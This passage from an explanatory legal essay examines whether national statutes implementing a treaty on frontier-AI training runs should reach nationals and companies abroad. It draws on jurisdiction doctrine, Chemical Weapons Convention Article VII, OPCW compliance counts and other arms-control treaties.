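# Should National Laws Implementing an AI Treaty Apply to Nationals and Companies Abroad?

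## When may a state's law apply to conduct outside its territory?

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it normally places no direct duties on the people and companies inside them. Each party therefore needs an implementing statute, a national law that turns the treaty's duties into duties of persons and companies. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning models trained at or near the largest scale of the day, would depend on such statutes too. No binding treaty yet regulates the training of these models.

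Suppose that a treaty forbids any training run above a stated size unless a government has licensed it. (A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters; engineers measure its size in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) If State A joins, its government owes the other parties a duty to prevent unlicensed runs. But a laboratory in A is not bound by the ban until A's parliament makes the unlicensed run an offence, says who can commit it and sets the penalty.

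A statute's reach depends on how it defines who can commit the offence. A ban worded "No person in A" does not cover an engineer who crosses the border and does the same work there. "No citizen or company of A, wherever they act" covers the engineer, but not foreigners who train AI models abroad and sell to A's residents. Sometimes the treaty specifies whom the law must cover. Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to cover its own territory and its nationals abroad, as the OPCW (2014), which administers the convention, explained in a letter to the United Nations. Where the treaty leaves the matter open, each legislature decides.

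Legislatures now often have to decide whether a law should apply to conduct abroad. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a study by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for developing and codifying international law, attributes the growth of such laws largely to the movement of people across borders and the rising number of multinational companies. AI training is easier to move abroad than most industrial activity, because a company can rent computers in another country and operate them from its own offices.

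### Five cases

Five situations cover most of the cases an AI statute would have to address. In each, State A is a party to the treaty, State B is not, and B's law allows the training run.

1. A citizen of A works for a laboratory in B.
2. A company incorporated in A trains a model in a data centre that it rents in B.
3. A subsidiary of that company, incorporated in B, trains the model there.
4. A company of B trains in B and sells access to users in A.
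5. The same company of B sells nothing in A.

A may have the same interest in the run in all five, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its owner is foreign, but A's legal authority over the run differs a good deal.

### Making law and enforcing it

The usual starting point is the Lotus case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt collided on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested that only French courts could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court, which found for Turkey.

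The Court held that a state may not exercise jurisdiction on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. Within its own territory, however, a state may exercise jurisdiction over acts abroad by applying its laws to them and hearing cases about them. The Court found that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to do this, limited only by specific prohibitions. France had argued that Turkey must point to a rule that allowed the prosecution. The Court instead asked whether any rule forbade it, and found none.

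Lawyers now distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the authority to make law for given persons or conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the authority to compel compliance by arrest, search or seizure. A third kind, adjudicative jurisdiction, is the authority of courts to hear a case. In the Lotus affair, Turkey could arrest Demons because his ship brought him to a Turkish port. If the Lotus had turned back to France, Turkish law could still have applied to him, but the Turkish police could not have enforced it.

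According to the International Law Commission, a state cannot lawfully enforce a law that it had no authority to make. But a law is still valid when the state cannot reach the offender. Some national courts have held this, and the Commission cites the French litigation against Yahoo! and a German case about Holocaust denial on the internet. A's parliament can therefore pass a valid statute on training in B even though A's police cannot enforce it there.

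The current authority of the 1927 judgment is disputed. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* objected to the idea that "every door is open" until treaty or custom closes it. States later reversed the outcome for ship collisions in treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, which leave criminal jurisdiction to the flag state of the accused's ship and the state of his nationality. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but concedes that it now meets "near-universal disapproval". He also notes that modern textbooks, unlike the Court, say that a state has jurisdiction over its territory and only in a limited number of situations outside it. As partial vindication of the judgment, he cites the 2020 arbitral award in the *Enrica Lexie* case, which found that India shared jurisdiction with Italy over the shooting of two Indian fishermen from an Italian ship.

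It is safer for anyone drafting an AI statute to assume that the textbooks are right and base each extension of the law abroad on a recognised ground of jurisdiction. Under both readings of the Lotus case, jurisdiction is rarely exclusive, so if state A may regulate a training run in state B, B may regulate it as well.

### The recognised grounds

ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a handbook for judges, lists five grounds; the list below has six because it treats effects separately from territory. The *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018, the American Law Institute's most recent summary of US foreign relations law, bases all the grounds on one requirement, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates.

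Territory is the primary basis for a state's jurisdiction. A state may regulate everyone on its soil, including foreigners, and may also apply its law to an offence that happens only partly there. If someone fires a rifle across a border and kills a person on the other side, the state where the victim was hit can try the killer. The Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned similarly in the Lotus case, where the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory.

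A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. The International Law Commission calls this principle well established and extends it to corporations, ships and aircraft. The US federal money-laundering statute, for example, expressly applies abroad when the defendant is a US national. However, common law countries tend to reserve this kind of jurisdiction for very serious crimes, so a duty to prosecute citizens for unlicensed computing abroad would depart further from their usual practice than from that of other legal systems.

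Under the effects ground, a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect" within its territory, even if no part of the conduct occurs there. The quoted wording is from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, an open casebook page. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies based in the United Kingdom, whose alleged conspiracy had hurt insurers in the United States. German and South Korean competition statutes have a similar reach. Foreign governments have objected to this ground more than to territory or nationality, and the disputes intensified when the United States applied its sanctions laws to foreign companies' business with third countries.

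Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its fundamental interests. The standard example is forging its currency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the 1987 predecessor of the current text, limits the principle to conduct aimed at the state's security or a few other state interests. American courts and legislators have since extended the principle to terrorism, and the International Law Commission thinks it may be relevant to new kinds of cybercrime.

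The victim's nationality is a further ground, which lawyers call passive personality. Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code of 1926 let Turkey punish a foreigner who committed a sufficiently serious offence abroad against a Turkish subject, if the police arrested him in Turkey. In the Lotus case, the judges expressly reserved their opinion on this ground, although commentators sometimes credit the judgment with endorsing it. The ground was long contentious, but it now meets relatively little opposition for a limited class of offences, especially terrorism.

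Under universality, a state may apply its law without any link to the offender, the victim or the place of the crime. It covers only certain crimes that concern the international community as a whole, such as war crimes. Denmark relied on it to charge an Iraqi general, Nizar al-Khazraji, over his alleged part in chemical attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. He escaped from Denmark in 2003, and the trial was never completed.

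Whether a ground for jurisdiction is enough by itself remains unsettled. The 1987 restatement required a state to act reasonably as well, which meant weighing its interest against those of other states, and presented this as a rule of international law. The 2018 version treats reasonableness only as a principle by which American courts interpret American statutes. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, agrees that state practice never supported a customary rule, but argues that older general principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still limit states in some of the same ways. He also criticises the drafters for saying too little about how weak a territorial link may be, as when a payment between foreigners involves the United States only because a bank there clears the dollars. An AI statute that covered a foreign run because of a similarly incidental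 contact would be open to the same objection.

### What a state may do and what it must do

The grounds for jurisdiction set the outer limit of what international law permits, while a treaty obliges its parties to use some part of that permission. For example, according to the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges parties to cover their territory and their nationals, but neither requires nor forbids them to claim universal jurisdiction. Sweden claimed it in its criminal code, which covers offences against the convention regardless of who commits them or where. Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland took the same approach. Most parties did only what the text explicitly requires.

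If the parties to an AI treaty behave as the parties to the chemical weapons treaty did, few will extend their laws abroad where the treaty leaves this optional. The companies most eager to avoid the rules could then base themselves in one of the countries whose laws don't reach abroad.

A treaty can also take permission away, as the collision treaties did when they reversed the result in Lotus. But it cannot easily enlarge a party's authority at the expense of a state that never joined. If A applies its statute to a run in B, and B declined to sign the treaty, A cannot rely on the treaty to answer B's protest and needs a ground that general international law recognises.

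### When the statute does not mention conduct abroad

If A's statute never mentions conduct abroad, a court may well read it as applying only within A's territory, even if A has a ground for applying its law abroad and its treaty obliges it to use that ground. American courts do so under a rule called the presumption against extraterritoriality.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the rule its modern force in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). In 2001, the bank had written down the value of HomeSide, its mortgage-servicing company in Florida, by more than two billion dollars. Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares outside the United States sued in a U.S. court for securities fraud, alleging that executives in Florida had manipulated the financial models. For some forty years, lower courts had decided such cases by asking whether enough of the conduct or its effects had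 occurred in the United States, and hence whether Congress would have wanted the law to apply. The Supreme Court rejected this approach as guesswork. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* quotes the Court's rule: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." The investors lost, although much of the alleged deception took place in Florida, because the provision they sued under concerned purchases and sales of securities, and theirs had occurred abroad.

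Stephan (2010), in *Morrison v. Nat’l Australia Bank Ltd*, concluded that Congress must clearly indicate that it wants to regulate conduct abroad, even where international law would permit the regulation. Congress responded within weeks of the *Morrison* decision by authorising the government and the securities regulator, but not private investors, to sue over foreign transactions.

Six years later, in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court turned the approach into a two-step test, which Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) sets out in a retrospective on the case. The European Community had sued a cigarette manufacturer under RICO, the American racketeering statute, accusing it of laundering drug money. Under the test, a court first asks whether the statute clearly and affirmatively indicates that it applies abroad. If it does, the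 court applies it as far as Congress provided. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

RICO has no general provision on whether it applies abroad, but it builds on other offences, some of which expressly do, such as money laundering by US nationals. All seven participating justices accepted this as a clear enough indication that RICO's criminal provisions can apply abroad too. They split four to three on private lawsuits, and the majority required an injury to business or property inside the United States, which gave the right to sue a narrower reach than the criminal provisions.

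*Abitron* (2023) tightened the second step. The defendants had put allegedly infringing trademarks on goods made abroad, some of which reached American buyers. Five justices held that confusion among American consumers was not enough for US trademark law to apply unless some infringing conduct had also taken place in the United States.

An American statute implementing the treaty might read, "No person may conduct a training run above the threshold without a licence." The words "no person" would not make it apply abroad. The securities provision in *Morrison* applied to "any person", and the Supreme Court found nothing in it to suggest that it applied abroad. The statute's focus would presumably be the training run, so a run in a foreign data centre would fall outside the statute even if an American company had paid for it. The case would be harder if engineers controlled that run from California,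 because a court would have to decide where training happens.

Counsel for the government could answer that courts should read the statute in light of the treaty it implements. Under a principle named after the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case, American courts should avoid reading statutes in ways that conflict with international law. But Ryngaert describes the presumption as now separate from that principle and dependent on what Congress intended. The outcome would be uncertain, and an acquittal would leave the United States in breach of its treaty. Congress can remove this risk with one sentence in the statute that specifies which persons and which remedies its foreign reach covers.

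The presumption against extraterritoriality is an American rule, and other legal systems have their own rules. The Permanent Court of International Justice observed that nearly all legal systems apply their criminal law to some offences committed abroad, in ways that vary from state to state. If a treaty relied on each party's default rule, its coverage would therefore differ between countries.

### Which ground reaches which case

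A may apply its law to a citizen who works for a laboratory in B on the basis of nationality. This basis is well established, but it gives A authority over the employee only. Because the laboratory is a foreign company, A can tell its citizen not to take part in the run but cannot forbid the run itself on this basis.

The nationality principle also covers the company from A that rents a data centre in B, since it extends to corporations. A may also have jurisdiction based on territory. If the company's staff plan, launch and monitor the run from offices in A, much of the conduct takes place there, and the 1987 restatement recognised jurisdiction over conduct that occurs "in substantial part" within the state.

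The subsidiary in B is a harder case. Because it is incorporated there, the law generally treats it as a separate person from its parent and a national of B, although states differ over how a company gets its nationality. A keeps full authority over the parent and could forbid it to finance or direct the subsidiary's run. To bind the subsidiary itself, A would have to treat ownership or control as a sufficient connection.

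A can again rely on territorial jurisdiction over the foreign company that sells access in A, because the sale happens there. A can attach conditions to the sale, including conditions on how the company trained the model. Punishing the company for the training itself is a bolder claim of jurisdiction, which A would have to base on the training's effects in its territory.

A will struggle to reach a company of B that sells nothing in A, because there is no link of territory or nationality. The effects ground requires a substantial effect in A, and a training run that ends without accident may have none. The 1987 wording also covered conduct "intended to have" such an effect, but a developer who takes a risk does not intend the harm. A could invoke the protective principle and argue that a sufficiently dangerous model threatens its security wherever the model is located. That is arguable, though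 the classic cases involve acts aimed at the state, and a commercial training run is not. If the model later injured A's citizens, their nationality might support a prosecution for some offences, but by then the licensing rule would already have failed. Universality does not help either. According to the OPCW, the ban on using chemical weapons binds even states outside the convention as a matter of customary law, but no such custom forbids large training runs. A would therefore have to persuade B to join the treaty or pass its own law.

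## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention require, and have its parties done it?

The first paragraph of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention specifies, in three clauses, whom each party's implementing statute must cover, so national legislatures decide only part of the statute's reach. The convention entered into force in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has counted the resulting statutes since 1998. Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the article almost word for word, so its wording and the parties' compliance with it are both relevant.

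### The three clauses

Clause (a), as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to "prohibit natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing anything that the convention forbids a state to do. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are entities such as companies. The duty extends to any other place under the party's jurisdiction "as recognized by international law", and the party must back the prohibition with penal legislation. According to the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by its director-general to the parties, these penal sanctions may be criminal or administrative. A country whose courts do not convict companies of crimes could therefore have a regulator fine them.

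Clause (b) obliges a party not to permit prohibited activity "in any place under its control", and mentions neither persons nor penalties. Control is a matter of fact, so the clause presumably covers places where a state has power without recognised legal title, such as foreign land that its army occupies. An equivalent clause in an AI treaty would cover a government data centre on a military base abroad. It would probably not cover the commercial data centre where A's company rents computers in State B, because the rental gives A's government no control over the building.

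Clause (c) requires each party to extend the penal legislation it passed under clause (a) to any prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A national of party A who makes nerve agent in country B therefore commits an offence under A's law, even if B never joined the convention and has no such offence of its own.

The clause ends with the words "in conformity with international law", which the convention does not explain. At a minimum, they seem to confirm that the duty to legislate gives A no right to send its police into B. In the 1998 note, the OPCW concluded that every party has to write the extension into its statute explicitly. American courts' presumption against extraterritoriality is another reason to do so.

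Paragraph 2 of the article requires the parties to cooperate and give each other legal assistance, which depends on how well their statutes match. A state often helps a foreign prosecutor only if the act is also an offence under its own law, a condition lawyers call double criminality. Suppose A prosecutes its chemist and the evidence is in a third country, C. If C has joined the convention but never passed a statute, its courts may have to refuse A's request, which could weaken A's prosecution.

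### What clause (c) leaves out

Companies are the most obvious omission. The OPCW confirmed in 1998 that clause (c) concerns natural persons "as distinct from legal persons". If an AI treaty copied the clause, A would have to punish its citizens who operate an illegal training run in B, but would have no duty to punish the company that employed them and owned the model.

In its 2014 letter to the United Nations, the OPCW summarised the duty as covering prohibited acts that nationals commit anywhere and acts within the party's territorial jurisdiction. The wording of clause (a) could support a broader reading that fills the gap, because "anywhere on its territory" describes the persons and not the activity, and a company with its head office in A is arguably on A's territory whatever it does in B.

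The convention also narrows the gap by forbidding parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to engage in a prohibited activity, and by requiring them to extend this ban to persons and companies in national law. Directors in A who order or pay for production in B are assisting it from A's territory, so clause (a) covers them and probably their company too. An AI treaty that copied Article VII but omitted the ban on assistance would lack this protection.

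Clause (c) also covers only penal legislation, so a party need not give its regulators power to demand documents from nationals abroad, inspect their work or order them to stop. This may matter little for chemical weapons, where the law aims to deter and punish. But a regulator of AI training would want to know about a large run before it starts, and a penalty afterwards is a poor substitute if the danger lies in the finished model.

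The third omission concerns lawful activity. Besides banning weapons, the convention requires parties to declare certain industrial plants, license the production of the most dangerous chemicals and admit inspectors. These controls are territorial. Article VI, which the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) quotes, requires controls on toxic chemicals "within its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". A citizen of A who runs a lawful factory in B does not have to declare it to A. This is harmless if B is a party, because B must then declare the factory itself, but if B is not a party, no state has to declare it.

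A training run that needs a licence is more like the lawful factory than like nerve agent, but its legal treatment would depend on the treaty's wording. If the treaty forbids training above a threshold without a licence, an unlicensed run is a prohibited activity, and a clause like (c) applies to A's citizens who carry one out in B. If the treaty only obliges each party to operate a licensing system on its own territory, the treaty itself does not prohibit an unlicensed run, so the same clause does not cover it.

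The convention does cover work in non-party states for the chemicals on Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous substances, including nerve agents such as sarin. Parties may produce these chemicals only in small quantities for purposes such as research and medicine. The treaty's annex on verification forbids parties to produce, acquire, keep or use them outside the territories of the parties, and each party must impose the ban on persons and companies. Clause (c) applies because the activity is prohibited to states. A chemist from A may therefore work with a Schedule 1 substance in another party's licensed laboratory but may not do the same work in a non-party, even for a peaceful purpose.

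That rule is probably a better model for AI than the ban on weapons. An AI equivalent would let A's citizens train large models only in countries that had joined the treaty and licensed the run. But the parties have been slower to adopt the chemical rule than the weapons ban. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) found that 102 of the 188 parties had fully prohibited such work in non-party states and three had done so in part, compared with 132 that had prohibited chemical weapons at home.

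Another early gap involved the OPCW's own staff. Inspectors learn companies' trade secrets, and the negotiators who prepared the organisation asked what would happen if an inspector leaked one. The inspector's home country might have a law against it, but most countries had not extended that law to their nationals abroad, where inspectors work. The negotiators considered giving jurisdiction to the Netherlands, where the OPCW has its seat, as well as to the home country, but reached no conclusion. Inspectors under an AI treaty would handle secrets at least as valuable, so the treaty would need to settle which countries could prosecute a leak.

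Clause (c) sets a minimum, and the few parties that claimed universal jurisdiction went beyond it. But as of 2014, the OPCW had found no prosecution for using chemical weapons that relied on universal jurisdiction under one of these implementing statutes.

### How national laws word the rule

The commission that prepared the OPCW's work circulated a model statute in May 1996, almost a year before the convention took effect. It begins "No person shall" and lists the prohibited acts. Its last paragraph extends the article to "acts or omissions by a national" outside the state's territory. The convention requires this only for natural persons, but the model's paragraph omits the word "natural". A country whose law treats companies as nationals could therefore copy the model and go further than the convention requires, perhaps without noticing.

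The United States put the rule in section 229 of its federal criminal code, which forbids any person to make, keep or use a chemical weapon. The section applies to acts in the United States, and to acts abroad if the offender or victim is an American national or the target is property that the US government owns, leases or uses. The last of these grounds is close to the protective principle. The section is narrower for companies, because it takes its definition of a national from immigration law, which covers citizens and others who owe the country permanent allegiance. A company is a "person" under the statute, so an American court could convict it for what it does at home, but the provision on nationals abroad does not seem to cover it.

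Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, by contrast, applies its prohibition outside the United Kingdom to British nationals, Scottish partnerships, and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. A British company that made chemical weapons in B would itself commit a British offence, whatever the nationality of its staff there. Sweden goes further and claims universal jurisdiction.

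These laws would treat the five earlier cases differently if their countries reused the wording for AI. The American wording would cover the citizen who works for a laboratory in B, but its nationality rule would not cover the company that rents a data centre there. The British wording would cover both, but not the subsidiary, because that company was created under B's law. The Swedish wording would cover everyone, including the foreign company that sells nothing in Sweden, but it relies on universal jurisdiction, which does not extend to training runs. The OPCW's 2025 report lists all three countries as parties whose laws contain every measure that the convention requires of all its members.

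### How many parties have passed the rule

In November 1998, more than eighteen months after the convention took effect, the OPCW reported to its members that 40 of the 119 parties had informed it of their implementing measures, as paragraph 5 of Article VII requires. Of the laws its staff had reviewed, 26 seemed comprehensive enough for the state to implement the convention effectively, and only 18 extended penal law to nationals abroad. Those 18 amount to 15 per cent of all parties, but this is a minimum, because some laws were still being translated and the OPCW did not state how many it had reviewed.

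The parties first reviewed the convention in spring 2003 and agreed in October on an action plan for Article VII. *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an essay on a blog about victims of chemical warfare, says that about 60 per cent of the parties had by then reported their measures and about a third had laws in all the key areas. These are rounded figures from a secondary source, and they do not show how many laws covered nationals abroad. In November 2005 the parties adopted a follow-up decision that called it "imperative" that the remaining states act without delay. In 2009 they asked the OPCW for annual reports.

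The table below compares the OPCW's count of parties whose penal law covers their nationals abroad with its count of parties that have any penalties for chemical weapons. The numbers of parties for 2011 to 2014 are calculated from the percentages the OPCW published.

| Date | Parties to the convention | Penal law covers nationals abroad | Share of parties | Penalties in national law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
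| November 1998 | 119 | 18 (of the laws reviewed) | 15% | no count |
| April 2011 | 188 | 114 | 61% | 132 |
| July 2012 | 188 | 116 | 62% | 132 |
| April 2014 | 190 | 121 | 64% | 136 |
| July 2019 | 193 | 126 | 65% | 146 |
| July 2025 | 193 | 132 | 68% | 150 |

The rows for 2011 and 2014 come from the OPCW's letters to the United Nations. The others come from its reports to the parties, including *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). In 2025 the OPCW also counted nine parties that had adopted the rule in part.

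Most of the growth happened before 2011. Over the next fourteen years, the total rose by 18 parties, while five more states joined the convention. The earlier pace is hard to judge because the 1998 count left out every country that had not yet sent in its law.

The gap between the last two columns has hardly changed. In each of the later rows, 15 to 20 more parties punish chemical weapons offences than punish them when a national commits them abroad. Some countries lack the rule on nationals abroad because they have no statute yet, but others passed the ban without extending it. Of the 193 parties in 2025, 52 had no such rule. Twenty-seven of those had reported no implementing law of any kind, and the other 25 had legislated on chemical weapons without covering their nationals abroad.

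In 2013 the parties agreed on a set of "initial measures", the minimum that even a country without a relevant chemical industry must adopt. They include definitions, controls on transfers, prohibitions, penalties and the rule on nationals abroad. In 2025, 132 parties had fully adopted the rule on nationals abroad, the fewest for any measure on the list, but only one fewer than had a full system for reporting transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals. 130 parties had adopted all the initial measures, including all 23 in Eastern Europe and 26 of the 29 in the Western group, but only 25 of the 52 in Africa.

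### What the counts do not measure

The figures are based on governments' own reports. In 2025 the OPCW received 136 answers to its questionnaire, and when a party did not answer, the OPCW generally kept that party's old entry. Only nine of the 27 parties without a reported law replied. Some governments described their laws as less complete than they had in earlier years, and several amended their answers when the OPCW asked. The OPCW attributed such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping in the ministries.

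Individual entries show how much noise this produces. The OPCW's tables marked Armenia's law as applying extraterritorially in 2012 but not in 2019, and in 2025 the OPCW listed the law as complete. In 2019 China had marks for prohibitions and penalties but not for nationals abroad, and in 2025 the OPCW listed its law as complete too. Either country may have amended its statute in between, or an official may have read the old one more carefully. The totals don't show which happened, and a rise of one or two parties in a year means little. For example, the OPCW's figure for 2013 is 122, one more than it reported in April 2014.

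The OPCW's indicator records only whether a party's penal law covers natural persons of its nationality anywhere, so its totals don't show how many countries followed Britain and included companies. That number would be more useful for an AI treaty, because companies normally carry out large training runs.

The reports also cover only which laws exist, not how courts apply them. The best-known conviction of a national for supplying a chemical weapons programme abroad is that of the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat, who was convicted of aiding war crimes, not of breaking a law that implements the Convention. Counting parties also gives Nauru the same weight as China. Whether the 52 missing laws matter depends on whether the citizens of those countries have the relevant skills and a reason to go abroad. Syria, which once had a large chemical weapons programme, is among the 27 parties without a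 reported implementing law.

National laws can also lag behind changes to the treaty, which would matter a good deal for AI because any threshold in FLOP will need revision. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change bound all of them from June 2020. Five years later it had taken effect in the national law of 82 parties, or 43 per cent, either because they had amended their rules or because they did not need to. Another 12 had begun the process, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not reported. Some countries copy the list of chemicals into a statute or regulation, so a parliament or an official has to change it each time. Others refer directly to the list in the treaty. A training threshold copied into a statute would go out of date in the same way as a copied list.

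### Why adoption was slow, and what helped

According to the OPCW, laws were delayed because governments had more urgent bills, elections replaced ministers it had already persuaded, ministries disagreed or did not know which of them was responsible, and some countries had nobody with the expertise to draft the law. None of these reasons is an objection to covering nationals abroad. Of the 27 parties without a reported law, 25 had told the OPCW about a draft, but some drafts had stalled for years. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia had abandoned theirs and were starting again.

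Model texts removed one obstacle to legislating for nationals abroad, but apparently not the main one. A model sentence on the subject was available to every government from May 1996, but two and a half years later the OPCW found such a rule in only 18 laws. The model may still have helped countries that legislated afterwards, but nobody seems to have compared those that used it with those that did not.

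The effect of political pressure is just as hard to isolate. The share of parties with laws in all key areas rose from about a third in 2003 to 47 per cent in July 2012, which fits the view that the action plan worked, although the rise took nine years. In 2013 the OPCW changed its standard from "all key areas" to the initial measures, and the number of parties with complete laws rose from 88 to 107 within about a year. Much of that increase probably came from the new standard, which dropped the requirement for controls on industrial plants.

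In recent years the OPCW has mostly reminded parties of their obligations and helped them with their laws. Between August 2024 and July 2025 it reviewed laws or drafts from six countries, held two sessions of a forum where officials examined their own legislation, and arranged a visit for four decision-makers from a country whose bill needed support. The number of parties with all the initial measures rose by two, the Philippines and Samoa. The OPCW changed both entries after examining new submissions and the information it held on each country's laws. The number of parties with a rule on nationals abroad rose by one.

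The OPCW says it follows up on missing laws through road maps, outreach and bilateral contact. The convention also allows stronger measures. The OPCW's executive council can ask a party that fails to comply to correct the problem within a set time, and other provisions allow sanctions.

By July 2025, 192 of the 193 parties had met their duty under Article VII to designate a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Only Somalia had not. A government can usually designate one without a vote in parliament. This is also the only duty in the article with a deadline, since a party must notify the OPCW of its authority when the convention enters into force for it. Compliance is probably high more because the step is easy than because it has a deadline, but an AI treaty could set deadlines for both designating an authority and passing the penal law.

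Making the clause mandatory seems to have had some effect. In 2014 the OPCW knew of 121 parties that had extended their law to nationals abroad, but it named only six that had claimed universal jurisdiction, which is optional. The mandatory wording doesn't explain all of the difference, because many parliaments would have avoided the more contentious claim over foreigners under any wording. A fairer comparison would be with treaties that let each party choose whether to claim jurisdiction over its nationals abroad.

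## What do other treaties require for nationals and companies abroad?

Some treaties leave that choice to each party, while others attach conditions to the duty or do not mention nationals abroad at all. The clauses differ in whether they are mandatory or optional, whether they cover companies or only human beings, and whether they cover only crimes or also activities that are lawful with a licence. Some also apply double criminality to the offence itself, so the act must also be a crime where the national commits it. That condition could matter most for AI, because State B allows the training run in all five of the earlier cases.

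### Weapons treaties

Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2023) calls the article a complete innovation, because no earlier arms limitation treaty had directly required domestic legislation. The article does not mention nationals or companies and prescribes no penalties.

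The parties' later statements suggest that Article IV does not require states to apply their laws to nationals abroad, although a lawyer could argue that these people are "under its jurisdiction" because nationality is a recognised ground for applying a law. At their 2006 review conference, the parties called on each other to apply their laws to "actions taken anywhere by natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", but only "if constitutionally possible". The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the passage. The condition would make little sense if Article IV already imposed the duty. The 2011 and 2016 conferences repeated the call, which includes companies but is a political commitment, not a new legal duty.

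Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 reproduced the convention's prohibitions exactly, as Pearson and Sims (1998) point out in *National Implementation Measures*. Parliament did not give the Act the same reach abroad as the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, including over companies, until 2001. The government may also extend this rule to companies incorporated in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or a colony. Without that power, a firm could avoid the rule by registering in Jersey.

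Pearson and Sims also describe a gap in British law in 1998. It was an offence to help someone make a chemical weapon, unless that person was a foreigner acting overseas, because the foreigner's own act broke no British law. Britain closed the gap with section 50 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which makes it an offence to assist a foreigner overseas with specified weapons-related acts. An AI statute could have the same gap. If State A's law does not bind a laboratory in State B, the laboratory's unlicensed run is no offence under A's law, and an engineer from A who helps with it may not be guilty as an accomplice.

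The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires each party to prohibit nuclear explosions by anyone on its territory or in places under its jurisdiction or control, and by "natural persons possessing its nationality" anywhere. This requirement is in Article III, which CTBTO's *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2026) quotes, and it follows the three-part structure of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nationality clause does not depend on the law of the country where the explosion happens. The treaty is not yet in force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it, but some states amended their penal codes when they ratified it.

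The territorial parts of Article III of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cover companies, but its nationality rule does not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a clause-by-clause analysis, the duty "does not extend extra-territorially to corporations". The CTBTO, which was set up to administer the treaty, advises governments to make companies liable, and ultimately their directors too, but it lists only natural persons when it describes how the law extends abroad.

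The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to extend their penal legislation to nationals abroad, while the test-ban treaty requires them only to prohibit the activity. The test-ban treaty's negotiators agreed that penalties under its territorial clause could be criminal, civil or administrative. The nationality clause also says "prohibit", so a party could probably enforce it with administrative fines too. The test-ban wording would suit an AI treaty better, because a regulator could fine a citizen without a criminal trial for joining an unlicensed training run abroad.

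In 1998, negotiators of a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention were considering a nationality clause identical to the one in the test-ban treaty. It covered only natural persons. Pearson and Sims reproduce the clause in square brackets, which usually mark wording that delegations have not yet agreed on. The talks collapsed in 2001, so the convention still has no binding rule on nationals abroad.

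Article 9 of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention requires each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activity "undertaken by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control", including through penal sanctions. Persons under a party's jurisdiction could again include nationals abroad, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded from the negotiating history that the article does not require jurisdiction over acts abroad. In the endnote explaining this conclusion in its *Model Legislation for Common Law States to Implement the 1997 Ottawa Convention* (2003), the ICRC also reported that many parties had nevertheless claimed such jurisdiction. It recommended doing so because offences against the convention are likely to cross borders.

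The ICRC's model law therefore covers citizens and domestic companies wherever they act. It also makes directors and managers personally liable for a company's offence if they consented to and connived in it, or if it was attributable to their negligence. However, the ICRC's information kit for governments, *Development of national legislation to implement the Convention*, advises states to cover acts by their nationals abroad but does not mention companies in that passage. A 2020 checklist on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website asks whether the law binds "your nationals or other persons on territory within your jurisdiction". A government could read that as covering its nationals everywhere or only those at home.

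The mandatory nationality clauses in these texts leave out companies, and only advisory wording includes them. One likely reason is that some legal systems do not convict companies of crimes, so their governments would resist a binding duty to do so. If so, an AI treaty that copied the chemical weapons clause and added "legal persons" could meet the same resistance.

### Bribery and computer crime

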